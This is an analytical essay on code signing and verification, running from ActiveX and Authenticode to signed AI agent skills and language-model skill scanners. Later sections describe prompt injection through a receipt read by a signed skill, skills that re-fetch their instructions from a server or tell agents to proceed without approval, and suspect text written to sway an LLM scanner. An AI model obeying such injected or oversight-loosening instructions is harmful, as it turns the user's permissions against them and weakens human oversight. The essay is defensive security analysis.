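Internet Explorer 3.0 used Authenticode, Microsoft's code-signing system, to decide whether to run an ActiveX control. At the default "high" setting, the browser refused unsigned controls. At "medium" it asked the user about them, and at the lowest setting it ran them without a warning. The journalist Lem Bingley pointed out in *Software Futures* in April 1997 that the browser treated any control already on the computer as safe, even if it had arrived unsigned, so choosing a stricter setting later did not undo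 earlier decisions.

An accepted control normally ran with all the user's permissions, yet publishers could get a signing certificate cheaply. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996), VeriSign, a certificate authority, charged individuals $20 a year and companies $400. It checked companies partly through Dun & Bradstreet, a business-information firm that rated their financial health. Applicants also had to pledge not to sign malicious code, but VeriSign did not have to examine any code before issuing a certificate.

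Microsoft argued that this would work because publishers would be accountable. Unlike anonymous code, signed code identified someone a harmed user could contact and, in extreme cases, take action against. Microsoft expected this accountability to bring online software up to the standard of software sold in shops. It also supported sandboxes for Java applets, and considered signing and sandboxing complementary because many useful programs needed more access than a sandbox would give them.

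Java 1.1 also granted full privileges in exchange for a signature. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, noted that applets signed with Authenticode received full privileges too. Many signed Java applets therefore had the same security model as ActiveX controls. Netscape Communicator 4.0 instead asked users to approve particular privileges, although it supported only broad categories at the time.

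### Exploder and the case against accountability

The first well-known test came almost immediately, on 17 June 1996, when Fred McLain posted an ActiveX control called Exploder that shut down Windows 95 and switched off any computer with the right power-saving hardware. By 23 August McLain had signed it with an individual publisher's certificate from VeriSign. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) answered that users now had "irrefutable proof of the publisher's identity" and that the decision to download was theirs.

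Microsoft was right about what Authenticode promised, but that promise was of little use here. Internet Explorer blocked Exploder by default until McLain signed it. Users could then accept the control, which still shut down their computers. The pledge and the identity check did not stop McLain from openly signing harmful code.

Felten doubted that signatures provided even accountability. Suppose a user accepts a control from publisher X, and a few seconds later something erases the disk. X may be responsible, or the damage may come from a control the user accepted from Y three days earlier. The evidence that would settle the question was on the erased disk. Felten thought signatures could make publishers accountable only if computers kept far more rigorous logs than consumer software did.

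Microsoft replied that Authenticode made downloaded software as secure, or insecure, as software bought in a box. But Hopwood observed that people read web pages far more often than they install programs by hand, and expect to be able to read a stranger's page safely. A risk that is acceptable for a few purchases a year may be too high for a day's browsing.

Hopwood's main objection was that attackers could misuse controls signed by honest publishers. A control called IntraApp, written for companies' internal networks, let users start programs by clicking icons on a web page. Its author had signed it, and Microsoft displayed a demonstration version in its online gallery for several months. The signature covered the control but not the page around it, so a hostile page could use IntraApp to run any program the attacker chose. IntraApp was a confused deputy rather than a buggy program, and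 its signature helped an attacker by making it look trustworthy.

In August 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, brought together twenty experts to discuss ActiveX. Its report, *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), was fairly sympathetic to the technology. The participants thought that Authenticode protected against deliberately malicious controls as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and that very few such controls existed. They were much more worried about attackers exploiting flaws in legitimate controls.

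Signatures kept those flaws exploitable for longer. If a respected company signed a control and later found a vulnerability in it, attackers could still offer users the old version with the company's genuine signature. Hopwood had made the same point in 1997. Internet Explorer eventually needed a separate Windows setting, the *kill bit*, to stop it from loading a particular control.

The workshop also questioned deciding whether to install software based on its source. Its participants wrote that people would ideally decide based on what the software could do. ActiveX gave users no good way to find that out, so they had to rely on the signer, who might be no better than they were at judging the control's safety.

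A certificate could also misidentify the signer. Kim and colleagues report that in 2001 VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Until people learned of the mistake, even a user who trusted only Microsoft could have accepted the impostor's code. Revocation exists partly for such cases, and researchers have since measured how well it works.

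### How often attackers obtain valid signatures

These studies begin with files that security companies have already identified as harmful or unwanted. They can show what kinds of signature attackers use and what happens to the certificates afterwards, but not what share of all signed software is malicious or how many attackers gave up because they could not get a certificate.

Readers need two distinctions to interpret the results. The first is between valid and invalid signatures. Invalid signatures include genuine ones copied from other files, which therefore fail the digest comparison. The second is between *malware*, such as ransomware, and *potentially unwanted programs*, such as software that fills a computer with advertisements. Unwanted programs often come from real companies with little reason to hide.

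Kotzias and colleagues examined 356,000 suspicious files from 2006 to 2015 and found that unwanted programs made up 88% to 95% of the signed ones. Recognised authorities had issued the certificates for 99.8% of the signed unwanted programs, compared with 37% of the signed malware. They concluded that identity checks were something of a barrier to malware but not to unwanted programs.

The largest study, published in 2026, supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues combined files from a public malware collection and a security company. They kept signed Windows programs that at least three antivirus engines flagged as malicious, which left 3,216,113 files carrying 43,286 different certificates. Their published counts break down as follows.

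| Signature | Malware files | Unwanted-program files |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 1,092,762 (82%) | 194,353 (10%) |
| Made with a certificate from a recognised authority | 228,206 (17%) | 1,685,767 (89%) |
| Made with a certificate from an unrecognised source | 9,872 (1%) | 5,163 (under 1%) |

Accountability seems to have some effect, since criminals who want to hide their identities use proper certificates much less often than businesses willing to sign their names. But the proportions depend heavily on how researchers collect files. Kim and colleagues, working with 1,053,114 signed malicious files from Symantec's data, put copied, invalid signatures at 31.1% of malware signatures.

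Kim and colleagues found that 34 antivirus products could stop detecting known malware once it carried a signature, even one that did not match the file. Windows warns users about invalid signatures, but these products had not checked them properly, even though the mathematics of signing was sound.

Attackers get valid signatures on malware mainly by stealing keys, as the creators of the Stuxnet worm did from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, or by persuading an authority to certify a false identity. Kim and colleagues identified 72 certificates that attackers had probably compromised and 27 issued to people impersonating legitimate companies. Eight publishers confirmed that their certificates had been compromised, and five of them had not known about it. Zhao and colleagues later found that 78% of stolen certificates were also still being used to sign harmless software, which helps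 explain why the owners didn't notice the theft.

An attacker may not need to steal the signing key. Kim and colleagues studied malware that infected developers' computers and inserted itself into the programs they were building, so the developers signed it themselves. Variants of this malware could spread from 180 developers' machines to 93,016 others.

### Why revocation did not keep up

Microsoft had compared the list of revoked certificates to a list of stolen credit cards, and expected it to be even smaller. The list stayed small largely because certificate authorities didn't revoke most abused certificates. Of the 11,797 recognised certificates that had signed malware in Zhao and colleagues' data, authorities had revoked 2,072, or 17.56%. Earlier studies, with different samples, found 17% in 2015 and 24% (27 of 111) in 2017, so there is no sign of overall improvement in a decade. Authorities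 have been more active in revoking recent certificates, and more of them now publish their reasons.

Revocation can fail even when a certificate authority acts. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) combined seven datasets to trace revocation from the discovery of an abused certificate to the user's computer. They found that authorities set revocation dates that left malware valid, and that news of a revocation did not always reach the computers relying on it. Zhao and colleagues measured the date problem again and found that 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates linked to timestamped files had the wrong revocation date, which left 2,792 malicious files valid.

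Some certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority has to sign its revocation notices, and by default Windows expects it to use the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. When the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that key. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,789 of the 9,725 abused but unrevoked certificates met the conditions for this problem, and one major authority confirmed that it could not revoke a certificate they had reported. Because of timestamps, malware signatures made with such certificates can remain valid indefinitely.

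Attackers also treat identities as disposable. After the certificate authority Sectigo revoked two of one attacker's certificates, the attacker used fake identities to obtain 16 more from Sectigo, which eventually revoked seven of them. Attackers who expect to lose a certificate have little use for a long one. Of the certificates that attackers obtained directly from authorities by deception, 84% were valid for one year, compared with 29% of those for harmless programs.

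Microsoft's accountability argument depended on a publisher's name being hard to replace. This is true of a large company, whose customers know its name and would stop buying if it signed malicious code, but an attacker with a supply of shell companies can switch to a new name for a fee and a few days' work.

### Where signing still helps

Signing remains standard because it solves narrower problems well. Kim and colleagues note that a computer can install an update automatically if it carries the same certificate as the original program. The user has already decided to trust the publisher and only needs to know that the update comes from that publisher. The signature confirms this, provided nobody has stolen the key.

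Signing also lets a gatekeeper decide which programs may run. A company can allow only programs from approved publishers, and current versions of Windows require signatures on drivers, which run with very high privileges. Microsoft later added SmartScreen, which considers the reputation of a downloaded program's publisher. In 2017, publishers with ordinary certificates had to build up a reputation before SmartScreen stopped warning users about their programs. Microsoft had therefore begun to use a valid name to track a publisher's conduct. This partly corrected its mistake with ActiveX of treating a known identity as evidence of safety.

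### Which skills carry signatures in late 2026

Agent skills need a signature that covers the whole folder, since changing one sentence in `SKILL.md` can matter as much as changing a script. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the folder of each skill NVIDIA publishes includes a separate file with a signature over the instructions, scripts, reference files and assets. By default, verification fails if anyone has added a file since NVIDIA signed the folder.

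That default avoids a mistake in Java's format for signed packages, which allowed a package to mix signed and unsigned files. Hopwood, who had helped design the format, warned that attackers could add unsigned classes to a package and use them against the signed ones. NVIDIA's verifier has an option to accept extra files, but the company advises against using it for production releases.

NVIDIA also says that its signature "does not prove a skill is safe". In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, signing comes near the end of the release process, after an automated security scan, tests with real agents and a review of the results. The signature lets users verify that the published folder is the one NVIDIA reviewed. This is a much more sensible use of signing than Authenticode's, because NVIDIA evaluates the skill itself before signing it.

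The remaining weakness is that checking the signature is optional. NVIDIA asks customers, or their automated build systems, to download its certificate, install a verification program and run a command. An employee who copies the skill's folder straight into an agent skips these steps. Internet Explorer 3.0 was better in this respect, because it checked every control it downloaded unless the user had turned the check off.

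Other vendors rely mainly on *pinning*, which fixes an installation to one version. The most precise kind uses a *commit hash*, which identifies an exact snapshot of a code repository. If a reviewer has approved one snapshot of `expense-report`, a pin lets every employee install that snapshot even after the author publishes another. A pin does not establish who wrote the skill, and it keeps old vulnerabilities in place until someone reviews a newer version and moves the pin.

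GitHub (2026) added commands for managing skills in April. A user can pin a skill to a named release or a commit, and the tool records the skill's source in the skill file, so copies of the file include it. This helps people trace a skill's source, but anyone who can edit the file can change an unsigned record. Pinning is optional. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, if the user doesn't specify a version, the command installs the latest release or, if there is none, whatever is on the repository's default branch. GitHub recommends that publishers make their releases unchangeable, but does not require it.

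Skills are increasingly distributed in *plugins*, packages that may also contain commands and connections to outside tools. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins had no version pinning or content hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was then in its publisher's default branch. Some marketplaces pin plugins to reviewed commits, but in September Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four leading coding agents had failed to check that they were installing the pinned code. According to the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to fix it in a product it was retiring.

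A common standard could have settled some of these differences. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for such packages. Crosley's *Agent Plugins 1.0* points out that the first version defines no layer for signing, provenance (a verifiable record of origin) or permissions. The omission fits the standard's scope, which, according to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0*, leaves installation, distribution and policy to each agent's maker. One product can therefore check a package strictly while another doesn't check it at all.

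| System | What it provides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's published skills | A signature over the whole folder | The customer, by running a separate program |
| GitHub's skill commands | Optional pins and a record of the source | The user decides whether to pin, and the tool fetches that version |
| Agent Plugins 1.0 | A common package format, without signatures | Each agent's maker sets its own policy |
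| Chainguard's public catalogue | Skills under continuing review | Chainguard, a software security company |

Chainguard's catalogue, like the reviewed marketplaces, relies on a gatekeeper to judge the skills themselves. Signing could help the gatekeeper show which copies it approved and withdraw approval later. As of late 2026, though, the major agents appear to have no common requirement that a skill carry a recognised signature before it runs.

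### What signatures can do for skills

Integrity checking works as well for prose as for programs. A hash function can detect a changed recipient in "email the report to the accounts department" without interpreting the sentence. Signing is therefore unusually well suited to skills, whose instructions are difficult for other tools to analyse. The protection ends if an attacker obtains the signing key, and a publisher who keeps the key in the same account as the skill's source files may lose both in one break-in.

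However, the signature covers the skill's text but not the model or the other installed skills, which also affect what the agent does. Nor does it cover a web page that the text includes instructions to fetch and follow. Java and ActiveX had fewer such problems because the code the publisher signed determined most of a program's behaviour.

Hopwood's IntraApp example is probably the closest precedent for the misuse of a signed skill. The `expense-report` skill could come from an honest department, carry a valid signature and still read a receipt containing a prompt injection. The agent would then use the employee's permissions under an attacker's direction, as IntraApp did on a hostile page. If the employee has stopped supervising the skill because it is signed, the signature makes the attack more likely to succeed.

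The missing evidence that Felten described might be less of a problem for agents. Many agents can keep a record of the skills they loaded and the tools they used, which would help an investigator connect an unexpected email with the skill that prompted it. The record would have to be stored where the agent cannot alter it, and it would show little of what happened inside a script. With such a record, a publisher's signature would be more useful after an incident than it was in 1997.

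Revocation will be harder to arrange. GitHub expects users, agents and scripts to move and copy skills, so a registry that removes a bad skill may leave many copies behind. To stop those copies from working, agents would need to check a current list of revoked skills whenever they load a skill, and have a rule for what to do when the list is unavailable. Authenticode's history suggests deciding early who will maintain the list and for how long, because certificate authorities lost the ability to revoke some certificates while malware signed with them was still in use.

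The Windows studies suggest that if public registries require signatures from identified publishers, some criminals will be deterred but others will still have valid certificates. Most undesirable signed skills may come from real businesses. One such skill might total expenses correctly but steer every traveller towards one hotel chain. Signing should work much better inside a company. The accounts department can sign `expense-report`, and administrators can configure employees' agents to accept only the company's own skills and withdraw a version when someone finds a mistake in it.

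## Checking code before it runs, and why instructions in prose are harder to check

A signature on `expense-report` shows who published the skill, but not what the skill will do. Static verification checks behaviour by comparing the code with fixed rules before it runs and rejecting it if it breaks one, whoever wrote it. This became one of the most successful defences for mobile code, and all the major browsers now apply it to programs in the WebAssembly format. However, verifiers have proved only narrow properties, and only for programs in languages with exact definitions.

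### What verifiers established about mobile code

Applets reached the browser as *bytecode*, compact instructions for the Java runtime. The browser could not assume that a Java compiler had produced it, because an attacker could write bytecode by hand. This mattered because, as Evans explains in *Hostile Java Applets*, the library's permission checks protected the user only if an applet had no other way to reach files and the network. An applet that could use an ordinary number as a memory address might bypass the library and overwrite the security policy.

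The bytecode verifier prevented this by simulating the program with types in place of values. Suppose an applet stores the number 5000 and then tries to use it as an object. The verifier records "integer" at the first instruction, finds that the second requires an object, and blocks the applet from loading. This check doesn't depend on what is stored at address 5000. The verifier also checks that every jump leads to a valid place in the program.

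Some checks had to wait until the program ran. An array index can be the result of any calculation, so the runtime tested it each time the program used it. The verifier also made simplifying assumptions, for instance that a memory location holds the same type throughout a procedure, so that it didn't have to follow every loop. These assumptions made it reject some safe programs, but according to Evans, a correctly implemented verifier accepts no unsafe ones.

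Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, dealt with machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. They wanted programs such as databases to be able to load other companies' extensions without the risk that a faulty one would corrupt the program's data. Their system gives each untrusted module its own segment of memory, in which every address begins with the same bits. Before any write whose destination is not known in advance, the compiler inserts two instructions that force the address into the module's segment. If $a$ is the address, $m$ a mask that clears the first bits and $s$ the pattern that identifies the segment, the module writes to

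$$a' = (a \mathbin{\mathrm{AND}} m) \mathbin{\mathrm{OR}} s .$$

For example, take eight-bit addresses whose first four bits identify the segment, and a module that owns segment 0110.

| Step | Write inside the module's segment | Write aimed at another segment |
|---|---|---|
| Address the module asks for | 0110 0011 | 1011 0011 |
| After AND with 0000 1111 | 0000 0011 | 0000 0011 |
| After OR with 0110 0000 | 0110 0011 | 0110 0011 |

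The two inserted instructions leave a legitimate write unchanged and redirect any other write into the module's own memory, where it may damage only that module's data. To keep a module from bypassing this protection by jumping past the instructions, the system reserves a register (a storage slot in the processor) for masked addresses and requires these writes to use it. Before the module runs, a verifier confirms that all of its code follows this pattern, so the user does not have to trust the compiler.

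The technique slowed programs by about 4% on average. Confining reads as well as writes raised the slowdown to about 22% on one of the two machines tested. The faster version confined only writes, so it protected data from damage but not from snooping. In *Omniware*, Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe soon applied fault isolation to mobile code on the web. In *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, McCamant and Morrisett later extended it to the kind of processor found in most personal computers, which is harder to handle because its instructions can overlap.

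*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed leaving the hardest work to the program's author. The recipient publishes a safety policy in formal logic.

1. The author compiles the program and supplies an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that holds every time the program goes round it.
2. A standard procedure combines the program and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
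3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The recipient derives the formula again from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the recipient needs only a simple program to do it. The code doesn't need a signature, because if somebody alters it on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered code also obeys the policy. One of Necula's examples was a short function that added up the numbers in a list, much like `total.py`. The proof established that the function read only valid memory and returned an integer, but not that the integer was the correct total.

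Google's Native Client, first released as an open-source research project in December 2008, used fault isolation to let web pages run machine code at nearly full speed. *Native Client* explains that the validator had to be able to break a program down into a definite list of instructions, so the rules banned code that modified itself. The validator then rejected any program that contained a forbidden instruction, such as a direct call to the operating system, or that could jump outside that list. The validator had fewer than 600 statements, which made thorough review practical. Early tests with randomly altered programs still exposed critical defects in it, and Native Client's designers put a second sandbox around the first.

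The browser loaded these modules without asking the user for permission. This would have been reckless with ActiveX controls, but a Native Client module had very little power. Native Client's designers intended it for pure computation and considered it unsuitable for programs that needed direct access to files or unrestricted access to the network.

WebAssembly returned to a bytecode, but one designed to be easy to verify. Its designers, from Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple, described it in *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* in 2017. A browser checks the types in each function before running it. According to WebAssembly's *Type Soundness*, a program that passes will follow its declared types and never access memory beyond what it defines. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* expresses the core language and its type system in Isabelle, a program that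 checks mathematical proofs, so these guarantees are better supported than Java's were in 1996.

| Method | What the user still has to trust | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Java bytecode verification | The verifier, the runtime and the library | A standard part of Java, which outlived applets |
| Software fault isolation | The verifier and the code that handles requests to the operating system | Native Client built on it |
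| Proof-carrying code | The proof checker, the procedure that derives the formula, and the policy | Browsers did not adopt it |
| Native Client | The validator, the runtime services and the processor | Google replaced it with WebAssembly |
| WebAssembly validation | The browser's validator and compiler, and any functions the web page lends the program | All major browsers support it |

The strength of the guarantee did not decide which methods survived. Proof-carrying code could express the richest policies, but Necula acknowledged that producing a proof might be slow and need human help, which would demand a lot of someone writing a web page. Native Client's problem was that its portable version worked well in Chrome but not seamlessly across browsers, as the Chromium Blog's *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* (2017) explained. Schuff's *Update on PNaCl support* (2018) set mid-2019 as the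 target for removing the portable version from web pages. WebAssembly offered similar protection and had the support of all the main browser makers. Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues (2018) reported, in a later version of the 2017 paper, that it had reached every major browser.

### Rice's theorem and the limits of verification

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that helps explain why verifiers try to check so little. It covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

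No checker can determine for every program whether it will ever send a message. If one could, it could also determine whether any calculation finishes. A programmer could add a line that sends a message to the end of a calculation that otherwise sends nothing, and the new program would send a message only if the calculation finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but examining every state a real computer could reach would take impossibly long.

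Verifiers get around Rice's theorem by rejecting some safe programs along with all the unsafe ones. Let $S$ be the set of programs that are safe in some defined sense and $A$ the set that a verifier accepts. The theorem rules out a verifier for which $A = S$ but allows one for which $A \subset S$. Wahbe and colleagues required masking instructions on every write whose destination was uncertain. A verifier can confirm that those instructions are present by reading the code, without predicting whether a module would write outside its segment. Similarly, a checker that rejected any script containing the means to send a message could show that `total.py` never sends one. It would also reject a harmless script containing a networking function that was never used.

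None of these methods showed that whoever wrote a program had good intentions. A WebAssembly program can pass validation and then mine cryptocurrency with a website visitor's electricity. Evans describes a class of malicious applets that annoyed or disrupted users without breaking any of Java's rules. More powerful analysis would not have solved this problem, because whether a program *should* do something depends on facts outside the program, including what its user wants.

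### Why prose is harder

A verifier needs a definition of what each instruction does. WebAssembly's specification provides one for every instruction, but English has no equivalent. The effect of "email the report to the accounts department" depends on the agent's model and on whatever else is in its context window. A proof about the sentence would therefore have to include a proof about the model, and nobody knows how to prove what a large language model will do with arbitrary text.

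Prose also has no fixed instruction set. Native Client's validator could find and reject the few instructions that call the operating system. English has countless ways to ask an agent to send a file, and many of the same words appear in warnings against doing so. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined instructions that loosened human oversight, for instance by telling the agent to proceed without approval, and instructions that tightened it. One rule in SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills, reacted to both "do not auto-approve" and its opposite. With help from a language model, SkillSpector flagged 90% of the skills that loosened oversight, but also 79% of those that tightened it and 85% of those that did neither.

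The text may also change after the check. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a published skill that downloads its instructions again every time it runs, so whoever controls the server can change what the agent does. Applets could also load more code, but Java verified each class as it arrived. Skill scanners usually examine a package when someone publishes or installs it. An agent could scan each new text before reading it, as Java did with classes, but the result would be less certain.

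The `expense-report` skill shows another difficulty. Its instructions include emailing the total to a particular address. This is proper if the address belongs to the employer's accounts department and the employee wants to make a claim. If the address belongs to a stranger, emailing the total leaks private information. If the employee only wanted to know the total before deciding whether to claim, even the accounts department should not receive it yet. The text can be identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the skill's folder.

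This last difficulty also arises with code. If `total.py` sent the email itself, a verifier that analyzed Python perfectly would still face the same three cases. Prose instructions add uncertainty about what the agent will do, but even with code it was already uncertain whether the user would want it done.

### How skill scanners combine rules and language models

Registries and companies still need to check large numbers of skills, and several use automated scanners. As of May 2026, NVIDIA's widely used *SkillSpector* looked for 64 patterns in 16 categories, in two stages.

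The first stage applies rules, some of which search for suspicious phrases or known malware. Others analyse a script's structure to find dangerous function calls, or trace data from where a program reads it to where it leaves the machine. The scanner also looks up the skill's software dependencies in a public database of vulnerabilities. Each finding adds 50 points to a score if it is critical, 25 if high, 10 if medium and 5 if low. The total rises by 30% if the skill contains executable scripts, and a score above 50 produces the recommendation "do not install".

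Suppose the accounts department rewrites `total.py` so that the script itself emails the report, using a password for the company's mail server. The rules could produce one high-severity finding for reading a credential and two medium-severity findings, for sending data out and for not declaring permissions. The score would be $(25 + 10 + 10) \times 1.3 = 58.5$, and SkillSpector would advise the employee not to install the skill, even though it is legitimate.

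The optional second stage is meant to correct such mistakes. A language model considers the context of each finding and compares the skill's stated purpose with what its code appears to do, as NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* explains. NVIDIA puts the combined system's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, at about 87%. The scanner does not run the skill, and it cannot analyse several kinds of content that NVIDIA lists.

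Other scanners divide the work differently. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines six. In Cisco's skill-scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity but cannot dismiss what the rules found, whereas SkillSpector's model can discard findings from either the rules or the model. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gives the whole job to an agent, which reads the files, audits them and then reviews its own conclusions. The skill-vetter scanner is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through an audit.

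### How accurate the scanners are

Yang and colleagues tested the scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. About a quarter of the malicious ones came from real registries, and researchers had constructed the rest. The table shows some of the results, including those for the rules that ClawHub, a large public registry, runs on its own submissions. *Recall* is the share of malicious skills that a scanner blocked, and *precision* is the share of blocked skills that were malicious.

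| Scanner | Recall | Precision | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 81.8% | 12.0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner, rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 88.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 81.9% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector, rules and Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 93.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector, rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 22.2% |
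| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 93.8% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 95.7% | 6.3% |

Language models help scanners catch malicious skills, especially when the malicious instructions are in prose. In one of the datasets, where the malicious behaviour was mostly in natural language, Cisco's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. Adding the Qwen3.6 model raised those figures to 96.8% and 64.5%. Yang and colleagues also examined the malicious skills that scanners with a language model missed. In 64% to 90% of these misses, depending on the scanner, it had detected the harmful content but rated it too low or dismissed it.

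The precision figures would be much worse in a real registry, because 60% of the test skills were malicious. If a share $\pi$ of all skills is malicious, and a scanner has recall $r$ and blocks a share $f$ of harmless skills, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, skill-vetter would block 93 of the malicious skills and about 620 harmless ones at the rates in the table. Only 13% of the skills it blocked would be malicious. This assumes its error rates would stay the same, but large numbers of alarms do occur in practice. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on about 84,500 ClawHub skills and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them.

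Many false alarms come from missing context, which also makes `expense-report` hard to judge. Yang and colleagues analysed 2,790 false alarms, of which 36% concerned access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill because the skill sent a secret key to an outside service. That service had issued the key, and the skill was using it to log in.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from 67,453 skills. SkillSpector reported possible data theft in 2.9% of the skills that the registry rated clean (1,196 skills) and 3.9% of those it rated suspicious (996 skills). The warning barely separated the two groups, possibly because sending data somewhere is often the purpose of a skill.

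Koc and colleagues mainly studied disagreement between SkillSpector, VirusTotal (which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs) and a set of rules for finding risky code. Of the skills that at least one of the three flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. *Context Matters* (2026) likewise found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace.

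The scanners look for different things, so disagreement does not prove that any of them is wrong. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Koc and colleagues interpret this as a difference in purpose, with antivirus programs recognising malware in bundled files and SkillSpector detecting excessive authority or poor disclosure. That is plausible, but several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model instead of human reviewers. The data therefore show that the scanners differ, but not which one is right about a disputed skill.

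Results for a single scanner also vary widely between studies, so a detection rate means little unless the threshold and the collection of skills are also reported. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner without a language model and counted any alert as a detection. The scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), it caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of 13 harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested it with a language model, and it caught 92.7% of malicious skills but flagged 1,465 of 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the same 4,000 but caught 21.6% of the malicious skills.

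Scanners that learn from examples have trouble with unfamiliar collections too. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier that performed well when its training and test skills came from the same sources. On skills from new sources, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had probably learned in part how particular datasets were written.

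A scanner can give different verdicts on the same skill even when it uses the same model. Yang and colleagues ran four scanners three times each with Qwen3.6. On 129 difficult skills from real registries, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% and SkillSpector on 57.4%. Cisco's scanner was the most stable, at 16.3%. Average accuracy barely changed between runs, so someone looking only at the averages would have missed the problem. Java's verifier, by contrast, gives the same answer each time it checks the same applet.

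There is good reason to expect these scanners to improve. Yang and colleagues used none of the strongest models available by late 2026. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that AI-Infra-Guard, running on the strongest models its makers tried, scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The makers tested it on their own benchmark, which probably inflates the score, but the wide differences between models suggest that better models help. Better instructions also help. After Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address the errors they had found, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from an average of 66 to 9. It also missed fewer malicious skills.

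Running a skill in a test environment can supply some of the missing context. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a system that repeats the test with the skill switched off, to see whether the skill caused the harm, and then checks whether the skill could have done its advertised job without causing harm. On one benchmark, the system caught 96% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.15% of harmless ones, compared with 43% to 54% for scanners that had a model or an agent judge the skill without running it. But a test run shows only what a skill did under the conditions of the test, while a verifier's conclusion applies to every run.

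### What is lost when the instructions are prose

Scripts in a skill are still code, so analysts can examine `total.py` with the same methods as any other program. This covers an important part of the danger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code patterns in all 76 skills that they confirmed as malicious. However, they found those skills by following up what their scanners had flagged, so the result cannot show how many malicious skills contain only prose. Most skills also have no scripts to analyse. In Koc and colleagues' data, only 10% included any code files.

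The sceptic could also point out that nobody ever verified the intentions behind a program. This reply is stronger, and it rules out the simplest version of the claim that prose is worse than code. Browser users never had proof that an applet was honest, so the move to skills written in prose did not take that proof away. Skill scanners have trouble deciding whether a skill should be sending an email, but verifiers from Java's to WebAssembly's were never built to decide such questions. A scanner that uses a language model can at least attempt an answer, so it tries to check more than those verifiers did, though less reliably.

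The main thing lost in moving from code to prose is the narrow guarantee a verifier can give. Google could say that no module accepted by a correct Native Client validator would call the operating system directly, whatever its author intended. Nobody can promise even something that limited about a paragraph in `SKILL.md`, such as that no agent reading it will send a message outside the company. In the earlier notation, a verifier's accepted set $A$ lies inside the safe set $S$. For prose, nobody can define $S$ precisely, and a scanner's $A$ includes some malicious skills and excludes many harmless ones.

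Without that guarantee, a determined attacker has more to gain from studying the check. Someone who reads the source code of a sound verifier learns only how to write programs that obey its rules. A scanner doesn't guarantee this, so its accuracy on last month's malicious skills may not hold for skills written by attackers who have seen how it works. A language model is also harder to trust as a checker. Reviewers could read all of Native Client's validator, but a language model is far too large and poorly understood for that. The model must also read the suspect text to judge it, and an attacker may have written that text to influence the result. NVIDIA has added protections against this to SkillSpector's prompt, which make the attack harder but don't rule it out.

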